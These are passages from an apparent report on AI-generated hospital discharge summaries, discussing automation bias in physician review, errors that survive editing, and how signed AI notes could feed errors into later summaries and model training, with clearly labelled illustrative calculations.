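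A draft can receive fewer edits and still contain more errors. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*, tested summaries from an Epic tool on 100 general medicine admissions at NYU Langone Health. Residents changed a smaller share of the AI text than of the physicians' text, yet senior physicians found more inaccuracies in the AI text, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, the tendency to trust polished output from a machine. Subramanian and Rosner (2025), in *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, point out that the residents' editing and sign-off were simulated, so the residents may have been more or less careful than with their own patients.

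Editing can also remove useful content. JUCM, an urgent care journal, describes a Korean study in which six emergency physicians worked on 50 cases. Notes they wrote with a model's help scored 4.23 out of 5 for completeness, compared with 4.03 for notes they wrote alone and 4.34 for the model's unedited drafts.

Reviewers probably notice invented facts more easily than outdated treatments or stigmatizing words that are familiar to them. This is an inference, because none of these studies measured how often reviewers removed such treatments or words. A doctor who reads that the patient has a rheumatology appointment can remember that nobody arranged one. If the draft repeats the department's usual prescription, or calls the patient noncompliant as last year's notes did, it matches the record, the doctor's memory and perhaps the doctor's own way of writing.

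The abbreviation errors offer some indirect support, since a wrong expansion can look like ordinary medical text. But they are factual errors, and a doctor who knows the current guideline might spot an outdated drug more easily than a wrong abbreviation. A trial could settle the question by planting equal numbers of invented facts, outdated treatments and stigmatizing phrases in drafts and counting how many of each reviewers remove.

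Even a reviewer who recognizes a stigmatizing phrase may not be immune to it, as the 2018 experiment with trainee doctors suggests.

### When generated notes become the record

Signed drafts can feed back into later summaries and into the training of future models, carrying their errors with them.

Researchers have observed parts of this loop separately. Clinicians copied errors from note to note long before language models arrived. In the pediatric trial, 16 of the 22 wrong expansions remained after review. According to HIT Consultant (2026), Mount Sinai research found that models tend to accept false statements written in the style of a clinical note. The article predicts that a summarizer could amplify an error in the record, including one that an earlier AI had invented. None of the hospital studies described here followed a generated error into a later note.

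Two of the evaluations could hardly have detected a model copying from old summaries. Mehri and colleagues withheld any existing summary of the hospital stay from the model, and the London group removed discharge summaries from the input in its development study. Both choices were reasonable, since a model could otherwise have copied the answer. But a hospital that leaves old summaries in the input would be using a different system from the ones tested.

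How far errors accumulate would depend on review. For a patient who keeps coming back, a simple model is:

errors in the next signed summary = share that reviewers miss × (new errors + share repeated × errors in the last summary)

The pediatric drafts contained 22 wrong expansions and 22 unsupported additions in 58 documents, or 0.38 of each per draft. If each new draft also repeated 90% of the errors in the last signed summary, and reviewers always caught the same share of each kind as in the trial, wrong expansions would rise from 0.28 per signed summary to about 0.80, and unsupported additions from 0.07 to 0.08. The 90% figure is invented, and reviewers might catch old errors less often than new ones because old errors already appear in the record and so seem confirmed.

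Training on generated notes could also slow the spread of new treatments. In the invented archive of treatments A and B, clinicians chose the newer treatment B 80% of the time by 2019, while a model trained on all the notes proposed it 22.5% of the time. If clinicians accepted the model's plan without thinking in 30% of cases and decided for themselves in the rest, B would appear in about 63% of new notes (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 22.5%). The next model would then learn from notes that include B less often than clinicians would have chosen it on their own.

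This is still a prediction, and it applies mainly to tools that propose treatment. A summarizer that accurately reports the doctor's choice would leave the share of B unchanged. In the London development study, the hospital's agreement kept prompts and outputs from being used to train the underlying model. That blocks this part of the loop, but errors can still be copied from one summary to the next.
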